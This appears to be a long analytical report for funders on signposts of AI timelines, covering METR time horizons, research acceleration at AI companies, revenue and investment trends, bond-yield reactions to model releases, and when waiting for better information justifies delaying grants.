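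METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from the report (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) make this hard for outsiders to settle. Both the 1.9 figure and the overall estimate concern well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI was already improving fastest. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

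OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, however, that agents working without human help succeeded only 46% of the time in October on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

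These gains have had a modest effect on OpenAI's models so far. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14. OpenAI's specialists also said people supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

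AI companies choose what to measure and what to publish, and outsiders have found their evidence hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its framing, small sample and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic has also said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagreed.

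METR also has a test that does not depend on a company's records. It measures an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Those models are already out of date, and the trial covered a single, heavily optimised project, but a funder could learn a lot from the same test on newer models.

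### How a reading becomes a date

The AI Futures Project's model turns measurements like these into forecasts. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI useful enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for reaching it from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster, and partly because he now thought an automated coder would need a horizon of one year instead of three.

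A simplified calculation shows how much each change could matter. It starts from a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, assumes a 2,000-hour work year, and uses METR's old and new estimates of the doubling time since 2023.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 3 years | early 2030 |
| 131 days | 3 years | spring 2029 |
| 131 days | 1 year | autumn 2028 |

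The faster doubling time brings the date forward by about ten months, and the lower requirement, which is purely a changed assumption, brings it forward by about seven more. The ten months also partly reflect a change in method, because METR estimated the two doubling times from mostly the same models but changed the tasks. Kokotajlo's actual model is more complicated than this calculation, and the trend also continued while he was revising it. But a funder who read only that the median had moved by more than a year would probably overestimate how much AI had progressed.

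The group's August update removed some of this guesswork but added more. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because the members found it easier to estimate an automated coder's uplift than its horizon. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2x today and 20x for an automated coder, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

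Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x would delay that date by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters much more. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, and autumn 2027 with the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. The choice between a controlled experiment and a staff survey therefore moves the date by two and a half years.

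In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Not all members had assumed this before, so their older and newer dates are not fully comparable. The November revision was based more on new evidence, because METR had reported a larger speed-up than the August model predicted. When a forecast is revised, a funder can ask what date the old assumptions would give with the new data, and treat only the difference between that date and the original one as evidence.

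### What the critics dispute

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to the premise that a task's difficulty can be rated by how long people take to do it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, added that METR had timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes. These are good reasons not to read a one-year horizon as the ability to do a year of someone's job, but weaker reasons to ignore the trend, since a flawed measure can still show growth.

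Marcus also dismissed a spring 2025 prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take more than an hour. About a year and a half later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The prediction was too optimistic, but AI came closer to it than he expected.

Naam's criticism is harder to answer because he uses data from real work. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap of 33 times would mean a delay of only about a year and a half, or five doublings at the recent pace, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

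OpenAI's published figures support him at 80% success but not at 50%. A rough curve through its results for the two task lengths gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though these estimates are less reliable because they are far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. The curve suggests that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

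Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks could have changed. If a fixed set of real tasks showed the same flat line at 80%, a funder should lengthen its timelines for any milestone that requires AI to work unsupervised.

The table gives the latest readings available in early December 2026. The levels in its third and fourth columns are illustrations.

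| Signpost | Latest reading | Would shorten timelines | Would lengthen timelines | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About a work week, at third hand | Doubling every 3 to 4 months throughout 2027 | Doubling slower than every 7 months for a year | Tidy tasks, with few long ones timed by people |
| METR's open-ended tasks | No useful AI-designed evaluations | METR's staff adopt AI-designed evaluations | No improvement while time horizons keep growing | Few tasks, graded by opinion |
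| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 166, rising about 14 points a year | Faster growth outside mathematics and programming | A year of growth well below 14 points | No level corresponds to transformative AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Nothing further | Nothing further | Saturated, and limited to one checkable field |
| Large training runs | No slowdown in time horizons by November | Larger gains than predicted for the computing power used | A much larger run that brings little gain | Developers rarely publish the inputs |
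| Agents' success on real research at OpenAI | 46% on 2–4 hour tasks, 35% on 4–8 hour tasks | 80% success on tasks of several hours | 80% success only on tasks of minutes through 2027 | Researchers choose which tasks to hand over |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August | A share above 80%, with faster progress to match | A rising share without faster progress | Anthropic's own models make the ratings |
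| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | More than double for another year, with the evidence published | A return to 1.3 times or less | Key evidence redacted, and well-specified tasks only |
| METR's expenditure horizon | $0 to $3,300 with older models | Tens of thousands of dollars on several projects | Little change with the newest models | One small, heavily optimised project |

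## What do investment, revenue, markets and employment reveal?

METR's tests and the companies' own research records come from only a handful of organisations and mostly cover tidy tasks. Economic figures reflect the choices of millions of people, who lose money if they buy AI that doesn't help or build data centres that nobody needs. But some of these figures change before AI improves and others years later, so even an accurate figure can be out of date as evidence about timelines.

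| Signpost | What it measures | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | What buyers of chips and data centres expect to earn | One to two years ahead of the models it pays for |
| AI companies' revenue | Use that customers think is worth paying for | Months behind capability |
| Share of firms using AI | How many firms have taken up existing tools | Often years behind |
| Profits and finished products | Whether AI has changed what firms produce | Often years behind |
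| Employment | Whether firms need fewer people | Often years behind, though hiring of beginners may change sooner |
| Long-term interest rates | What lenders expect over the coming decades | Ahead in principle, but economists dispute the direction |

### Investment as cause and signal

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this goes on chips and data centres. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending.

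Companies that spent $725 billion every year would eventually need to earn at least that much annually from the investment, and more to cover electricity and staff. The $725 billion is about seven times what the leading AI developers earn now, but about 7% of the $10 trillion a year that Todd associates with AGI. Some of the spending also supports ordinary cloud computing and advertising. A company can therefore justify the spending without expecting AI to transform the world, as long as it expects AI to become a very large industry.

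*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter reach a stronger conclusion. Their economic model implies that investors expect high economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. But the model combines capital spending with the industry's own forecasts, so its result depends partly on how reliable those forecasts are. The four companies' plans also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because each company may be spending partly to avoid falling behind the others.

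Investment also causes progress, since it pays for the computing power that developers use to train and run models. If chips become 30% more efficient each year, 77% more money buys about 2.3 times as much computing power. Epoch AI measured similar growth, about 2.5x a year, in the computing capacity that companies add each quarter. A funder whose timeline already assumes such growth should change that timeline very little when they learn of the spending behind it.

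Spending plans would be much better evidence if only transformative AI could repay them. If several companies together committed $5 trillion a year, they would need income of about half Todd's $10 trillion, though they could be wrong to expect that much.

### Extrapolating revenue to $10 trillion

In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. He says this revenue grew 3x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at 5.5x a year in the first nine months of 2026. He guesses that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, which here means AI that can do most remote work.

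Revenue must grow a hundredfold to go from $100 billion to $10 trillion. If it multiplies by g each year, that takes log 100 / log g years, which is 4.2 years at 3x and 2.7 years at 5.5x. Todd rounds these to 4 and 2.5. The table starts from the end of September 2026 and adds an invented, slower growth rate.

| Growth each year | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |
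| 3x | Late 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 5.5x | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Todd calls the $10 trillion target an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under a tenth of the world economy, while white-collar workers earn about a quarter of it. If $1 trillion were the right target, AGI would arrive one to two years sooner at the two faster rates. AI might also be able to do most remote work well before it earned $10 trillion, because firms take time to adopt it and competition could make its work much cheaper than human work.

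A more serious problem is that fast growth rarely stays constant as a business gets bigger. Suppose revenue grows 5.5x in the first year and the growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, then halves every year. Revenue would grow 2.3x in the second year and 1.5x in the third, and eventually level off at about $3 trillion. So far, actual revenue growth has sped up for two years, but a funder looking only at the first year's figures couldn't have told whether growth would slow or speed up.

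The supply of chips could also slow revenue growth. If revenue grew 5.5x a year and computing power 3x, revenue per unit of computing power would have to rise about fivefold by the time revenue reached $10 trillion. More efficient models could make that possible, but so far developers have often passed such savings on as lower prices.

Todd thinks revenue would stall if AI stopped improving at long, messy work. Customers would automate the clearly defined tasks and then have little reason to buy more. Free open-source models would catch up with the leading models and cut the profits of the companies that develop them, leaving less money for research. If revenue growth fell below 2x a year while chips were plentiful, that would therefore be good evidence for his long scenario.

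Revenue growth could also speed up. An AI that needs constant checking saves only part of a worker's time, while one that can replace the worker is worth the whole salary and is easier to introduce. A small improvement near the point where AI can replace a worker could therefore bring in a lot of revenue.

### Which revenue figures are unconfirmed

The largest revenue figures come from anonymous sources. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was earning close to $70 billion a year in late September, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. Reuters cited a single source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) for Anthropic's run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI's chief financial officer has confirmed an older figure, more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News.

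One reason to doubt the OpenAI figure is that The Business Times put the company's annual revenue at just over $40 billion in mid-August. Revenue is unlikely to have grown by about 75% in under seven weeks, so one of the reports may be wrong or out of date, or they may count different things.

The two unconfirmed figures add up to $135 billion. If the projection started from that total instead of $100 billion, revenue would reach $10 trillion only two or three months sooner. The growth rate affects that date far more, and a single wrong report could distort the rate badly. A funder should calculate growth over at least a year, preferably from audited accounts.

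### Why slow adoption is weak evidence

Most businesses have changed much less than AI companies' revenue has. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

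Software shows the same gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The gap could exist because coding is only part of making software. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If coding is about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30% when nothing else changes. If AI never becomes good at the other tasks, Todd's long scenario is right. But teams may not have reorganised yet, in which case releases should catch up within a few years.

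Employment data are just as hard to interpret. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap may be an early sign of wider job losses, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. It may also partly reflect a weak market for graduates in those fields. A large rise in unemployment caused by AI would be clearer evidence, but it would probably come too late to help a funder prepare.

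Slow adoption is likely whether transformative AI is near or far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption as slow as today's is 80% likely if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and 95% likely if it does not. A funder who starts with a 50% probability of arrival by 2035 should then lower it only to 46% after seeing slow adoption. If adoption suddenly became fast, the funder should instead raise it from 50% to 80%.

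Adoption is likely to be slow in both cases, partly because firms need time to test AI, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, so their use mostly reflects older models. AI could also speed up its own development inside a few companies while most other firms hardly used it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research at a time when more than three-quarters of US firms did not use AI.

The number of firms using AI also doesn't show how much each one uses it. Revenue growing at 5.5x a year triples in eight months, while the share of US firms using AI rose by about a fifth. Most of the extra revenue must have come from existing customers who spent more, or from customers the Census Bureau doesn't count, such as individuals and foreign companies.

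Slow adoption is evidence mainly against forecasts that require the whole economy to change soon. Someone who expects economic growth to reach 30% by 2028 should be surprised that so few firms use AI, but low adoption is consistent with AI automating research at a few companies by then.

### Why interest rates should rise before transformative AI

Long-term interest rates could give earlier warning, because people who lend for 30 years have to think about the world 30 years from now. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether people expected it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to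 attract lenders.

Economists relate the real interest rate, r, to the economy's growth rate, g, with the equation r = ρ + σg. Here σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years, and ρ is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extra 3% annual risk of extinction would add about three percentage points to the real rate.

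Real rates were far below 31%. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of minus 2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that market rates were decisively inconsistent with transformative AI arriving within ten years. If investors were badly wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply to fund urgent work.

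The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. It compares real interest rates with growth, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, and finds that higher expected growth raises long-term rates.

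The evidence about extinction is less direct, because nobody can compare interest rates before and after an extinction. The forum post relies on evidence of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

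The effect on rates is much smaller when transformative AI is only a possibility. Suppose it has a 20% chance of arriving in exactly five years, and growth is 2% without it and 30% afterwards. With the same values of σ and ρ, the ten-year real rate rises from 3.0% to 4.6%. It would rise to about 5.8% if lenders cared only about average growth. But a bond's payout is worth little to an owner whom transformative AI has already made much richer, so the bond's price depends mostly on the 80% chance that growth stays at 2%.

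A rise of 1.6 percentage points would be hard to attribute to AI. The US ten-year real rate rose from below minus 1% in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, an increase of more than 2.5 points. OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November, so other forces must have caused nearly all of that increase. Population growth and longer retirements also affect rates. Chow and colleagues reply that economic growth of 30% would overwhelm these forces. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth, but not if they think it has a 1 in 5 chance.

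### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate AI from the other forces by looking at the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. They measured how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates those bonds pay at current prices) changed up to 30 trading days before and after each release.

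Yields fell after the releases, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. If investors had thought a release brought transformative AI closer, yields should have risen. In the 20% example above, a 10-basis-point fall would correspond to a drop of a little over one percentage point in the probability of transformative AI.

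Andrews and Farboodi's earlier version, published in 2025, had already found lower yields around releases in 2023 and 2024. The newer version also classifies a release as good news about AI progress if Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. The pair compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates. The p-values in the table show how often random dates would produce changes at least as extreme, adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

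| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The fall around good news is unlikely to be chance if release dates are as random as this test assumes. Leaving out any three releases doesn't reverse the fall, although leaving out some sets of three makes it statistically insignificant. For longer-term bonds, it remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. A different test, which allows releases to influence each other's timing, gives weaker results, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.120 for good news.

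The main weakness is that the releases were close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, and each has a 61-day window, so an average trading day that year belonged to about four windows. The method separates the overlapping windows by assuming every release has the same effect. Most of the fall in yields also began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early testers may have leaked the news, but something unrelated to AI may also have been pushing yields down.

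### Why yields might fall on good news

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to estimate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of annual risk. It is hard to see why investors would expect slower growth after releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi treat these estimates with caution and discuss several other explanations.

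Inequality could keep interest rates low even if transformative AI speeds up growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but pushes the risk-free interest rate down to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his summary. In his model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines bond prices may earn less from their work, so they have more reason to save even though the economy is growing.

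Chow and colleagues had already considered inequality and thought it would matter less. They argued that the richest investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth above 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. The disagreement is therefore partly about who sets the price of bonds. Maresca's own models also give different results. In his 2025 paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, expecting transformative AI raises interest rates before it arrives.

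A follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This gives some support to explanations based on who gains. Maresca's newer model would predict this pattern if closed models mostly enrich a few owners and open ones spread the gains more widely. However, few releases are open, and they differ from closed ones in other ways.

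A different explanation involves government finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises spending. That makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. Ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points in the three days around releases. By that estimate, investors would have needed to expect less than 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year to produce the fall.

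If this explanation were right, the cost of insuring against a US government default should also have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that cost. Their data can't show which explanation is right, so they don't choose between them.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth might bring new kinds of goods instead of more of the same ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2040 has good reason to save for it. The standard formula omits this reason to save because it treats growth as a single quantity.

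### How much a funder can learn from markets

Low interest rates are now weaker evidence against early arrival than they seemed in 2023. One respectable model predicts higher rates and another predicts lower ones, so neither a rise nor a fall should change timeline beliefs much. An extreme result would be the most useful. If real rates rose well above 5%, the highest level in the data Chow and colleagues used, and neither inflation nor fear of default explained the rise, a funder should take shorter timelines more seriously.

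Perhaps few investors have any view about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues estimate that if markets were badly wrong, investors could make more than $1 trillion from US government bonds alone, which should be enough to attract attention. But the bet is unusually awkward. Someone who expects extinction in 2035 gains only if other investors change their minds early enough to leave time to spend the winnings, and someone who expects abundance will have little need for the money. Either investor might also lose money for years while inflation and central banks moved interest rates for other reasons.

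The bond study suggests that investors pay attention to AI, though they may see it as important but not transformative. Their reactions also tended to match those of Metaculus forecasters, who were watching the same releases. A funder who already follows those forecasts should not treat the market's reactions as fully independent evidence.

### What an investment collapse would show

If spending on AI collapsed, many people would conclude that transformative AI was a long way off. They would be right if companies stopped investing because new models no longer improved, or because customers cancelled after finding that AI couldn't do long, messy work. A collapse for either of these reasons would be much more likely in Todd's long scenario than in the other two.

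A collapse caused by a recession or a financial crisis would be little evidence of how hard transformative AI is to build, but it would still delay AI because companies would buy fewer chips. If growth in computing power fell from 3x to 1.5x a year for three years, developers would end up with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise have had. That would be a delay of a little under two years if growth then returned to 3x, and longer if chipmakers had cancelled new factories in the meantime.

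Even if revenue stopped growing, some large projects would probably go ahead. Todd thinks at least one company would still attempt a $10 billion training run, because developers already have nearly enough chips for it. Companies would also keep using the data centres they had already built. Similarly, the number of internet users kept rising after 2000, even though many internet companies went bankrupt.

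Good news about AI can also make share prices fall. In January 2025, shares in Western AI companies crashed after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how cheaply it could train a capable model. Todd calculates that DeepSeek's model was about ten times as efficient as the original GPT-4, roughly in line with the existing trend for a model released almost two years later. Shares fell because investors feared for Western companies' profits, not because AI progress had slowed.

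Share prices are hard to interpret even without a crash. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth would raise companies' future profits but could also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the US stock market nor shares in Nvidia moved consistently around model releases.

To find the cause of a collapse, a funder could check how much work customers were giving to AI and how much they paid for it. If use kept growing while prices fell, competition would be the likely cause, and timelines might hardly need to change. If use fell and new models also stopped improving on METR's tests, the funder should move a large part of its probability to later decades.

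## When is waiting for better information worth its cost to a funder?

Waiting for better information about AI timelines helps a funder only if the information leads to better spending, and projects go without money in the meantime. If AI investment collapsed, for example, a funder could move much of its probability of transformative AI to later decades and still make the same grants.

### Where the idea of option value comes from

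Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying decisions about wild land. The starting point was Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In a later account, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a landowner who must choose in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract or develop it. Nobody can undo development. The owner doesn't yet know which use will be worth more in the second period, but will know by the time it starts. Leaving the land wild at first then has an extra value, called option value:

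E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the second-period benefits of developed and preserved land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term describes an owner who learns the benefits before choosing, and the second describes one who must choose using today's averages. Choosing after learning is never worse on average, so option value is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

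Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result in a different way in their 1994 book on business investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs $900 and will earn $100 this year. From next year it will earn either $150 or $50 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $200 on average. If the firm waits a year, it can choose not to build if earnings fall. Waiting is therefore worth about $341 today, even though the firm gives up the first year's income.

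Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. The OECD gives three conditions for this value: uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more.

Grants usually meet these conditions, because a foundation can rarely get its money back. Missing an opportunity can be just as permanent, though. The landowner can still develop next year, but a funder who waits until a government has written its AI law has missed the chance to pay for advice on drafting it. Waiting is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than what the funder loses by waiting.

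### Two grants and an imperfect signal

Suppose a funder must choose between two grants, again with invented numbers. Grant A founds a research field. It does 10 units of good per dollar if transformative AI arrives late, after the field has had time to grow, but only 2 if AI arrives early. Grant B pays for quick work that does 5 units either way. The funder gives early arrival a 40% chance.

Committing to A now gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, and B gives 5, so a funder who has to choose today should choose A. A funder who knew which case was true would choose A in the late case and B in the early case, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 on average. Perfect information therefore adds 1.2, or about 18%, and no other information could add more. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows more generally that option value can't exceed the value of information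 in the whole decision.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose that in three years the funder will get a signal, either "early" or "late", that is right 80% of the time whether arrival is actually early or late. There is a 56% chance that the signal is "late". The probability of early arrival then falls to 14%, and A yields 8.86. There is a 44% chance that the signal is "early", in which case the probability of early arrival rises to 73%. A would then yield only 4.18, so the funder switches to B and gets 5. The average is 0.56 × 8.86 + 0.44 × 5 = 7.16.

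All of the gain comes from switching to B after an "early" signal. If the funder kept choosing A, the average would still be 6.8. Since 6.8 is about 95% of 7.16, waiting is worthwhile only if three years of delay reduces the grant's value by less than about 5%, or 1.7% a year.

| Accuracy of the signal | Average value after the signal | Largest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.80 | None |
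| 75% | 6.95 | 2% |
| 80% | 7.16 | 5% |
| 90% | 7.58 | 10% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 15% |

In this example, a signal that is right 70% of the time has no value. It can raise the probability of early arrival to 61%, but A is still slightly better than B at that point, so the funder would have a better timeline forecast but make the same grant. The signal has to be right more than about 71% of the time to have any value.

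An accuracy of 80% is hard to achieve. Such a signal would remove about 35% of the uncertainty in this example, while the best single questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of catastrophe removed around 5%. Signposts for dates probably remove more than that, and a funder can combine several. But three years of evidence could easily be worth nothing to a funder in this position.

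### How much delay costs

A deferrable cause might lose 1% of its value for each year of delay, or about 3% over three years. Waiting for the 80% signal would still be worthwhile, yielding 6.95 compared with 6.8 for acting now. A time-critical cause might lose 10% a year. Waiting three years for the same signal would then yield only 5.2, and even perfect information would yield only 5.8, so no forecast could justify the delay.

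Much AI safety work looks time-critical. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, the media and AI companies, and that later funding can't easily make up for lost time. It concludes that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late.

Some work outside AI is also hard to postpone. In a comment on an August 2026 forum post about saving money, Denkenberger cited growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to AGI, so this work would have to be finished before then.

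Few funders face an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann notes that some of the standard results change when a landowner can develop any amount of the land. A foundation can also act in part, by funding its time-critical grants this year and holding back only the money for grants that can wait. It can also spread money over both kinds of grant, which makes sense if the tenth project in a field does less good than the first.

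### If AI arrives during the wait

The calculation assumes that AI can't arrive during the three years. Suppose instead that the 40% chance of early arrival includes a 10% chance of arrival in those years, and that money still held when AI arrives does no good. The average value of waiting then falls from 7.16 to 6.72. Committing to A now is worth 6.8, so it is better than waiting even if delay has no other drawback.

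The result depends on how much good the held money could still do if the funder spent it at the last minute. At 2 units per dollar, waiting would average 6.92. At 5 units per dollar, it would average 7.22, slightly better than in the original example, because arrival is a perfectly reliable signal.

An "early" signal is also less persuasive if it comes after a wait in which transformative AI has not arrived. After three years without arrival, the probability of early arrival falls from 40% to 33%, and the signal raises it to only 67%, compared with 73% before the wait. If 15 of the original 40 percentage points had fallen within those three years, the same signal would only leave the funder indifferent between A and B, so it would be worth nothing.

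A model of AI safety funding suggests that last-minute spending can be valuable. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate how fast a single funder should spend to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They allow for a "fire alarm" that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. The model's measure of success is 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder gets six months' warning and can spend a tenth of its money in that time. It is 56% higher if the funder gets a year's warning and can spend a fifth.

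In Cook and Corlouer's model, the alarm raised the best spending rate, which they had not expected. They also had to assume that the funder would recognise the alarm, which is doubtful because people disagree about whether AGI already exists. A foundation that plans to rely on last-minute spending would need people and projects ready to receive the money.

### When held money grows

If held money earns 5% a year after inflation, three years of growth raise the value of waiting from 7.16 to 8.29, and waiting is worthwhile unless the good a dollar can do falls by more than about 18% in that time. But growth alone would raise 6.8 to 7.87 for a funder who learned nothing, so most of the advantage in this case comes from investing. The funder should therefore treat waiting as an investment decision and ask how much good a dollar will do in three years.

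The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can with Ord, thinks the returns could be far larger. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a conversation in which he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously. They argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, when a foundation could pay AI systems to do research without finding and training people.

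In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill's draft suggested large donors might give about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30 to 50%. She argues that other donors interested in AI already hold AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast as the money a donor saves. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion dollars in annual funding.

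Her example assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving. That would follow if each doubling of total funding did the same amount of good, because the value of an extra dollar would then be inversely proportional to the total. A donor whose money grew tenfold while everyone else's did the same would gain no impact by waiting, and would lose impact if new donors arrived. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) makes a similar case for giving more before Anthropic's newly rich staff start to give. The argument would be much weaker if AI workers could absorb unlimited money without lower returns.

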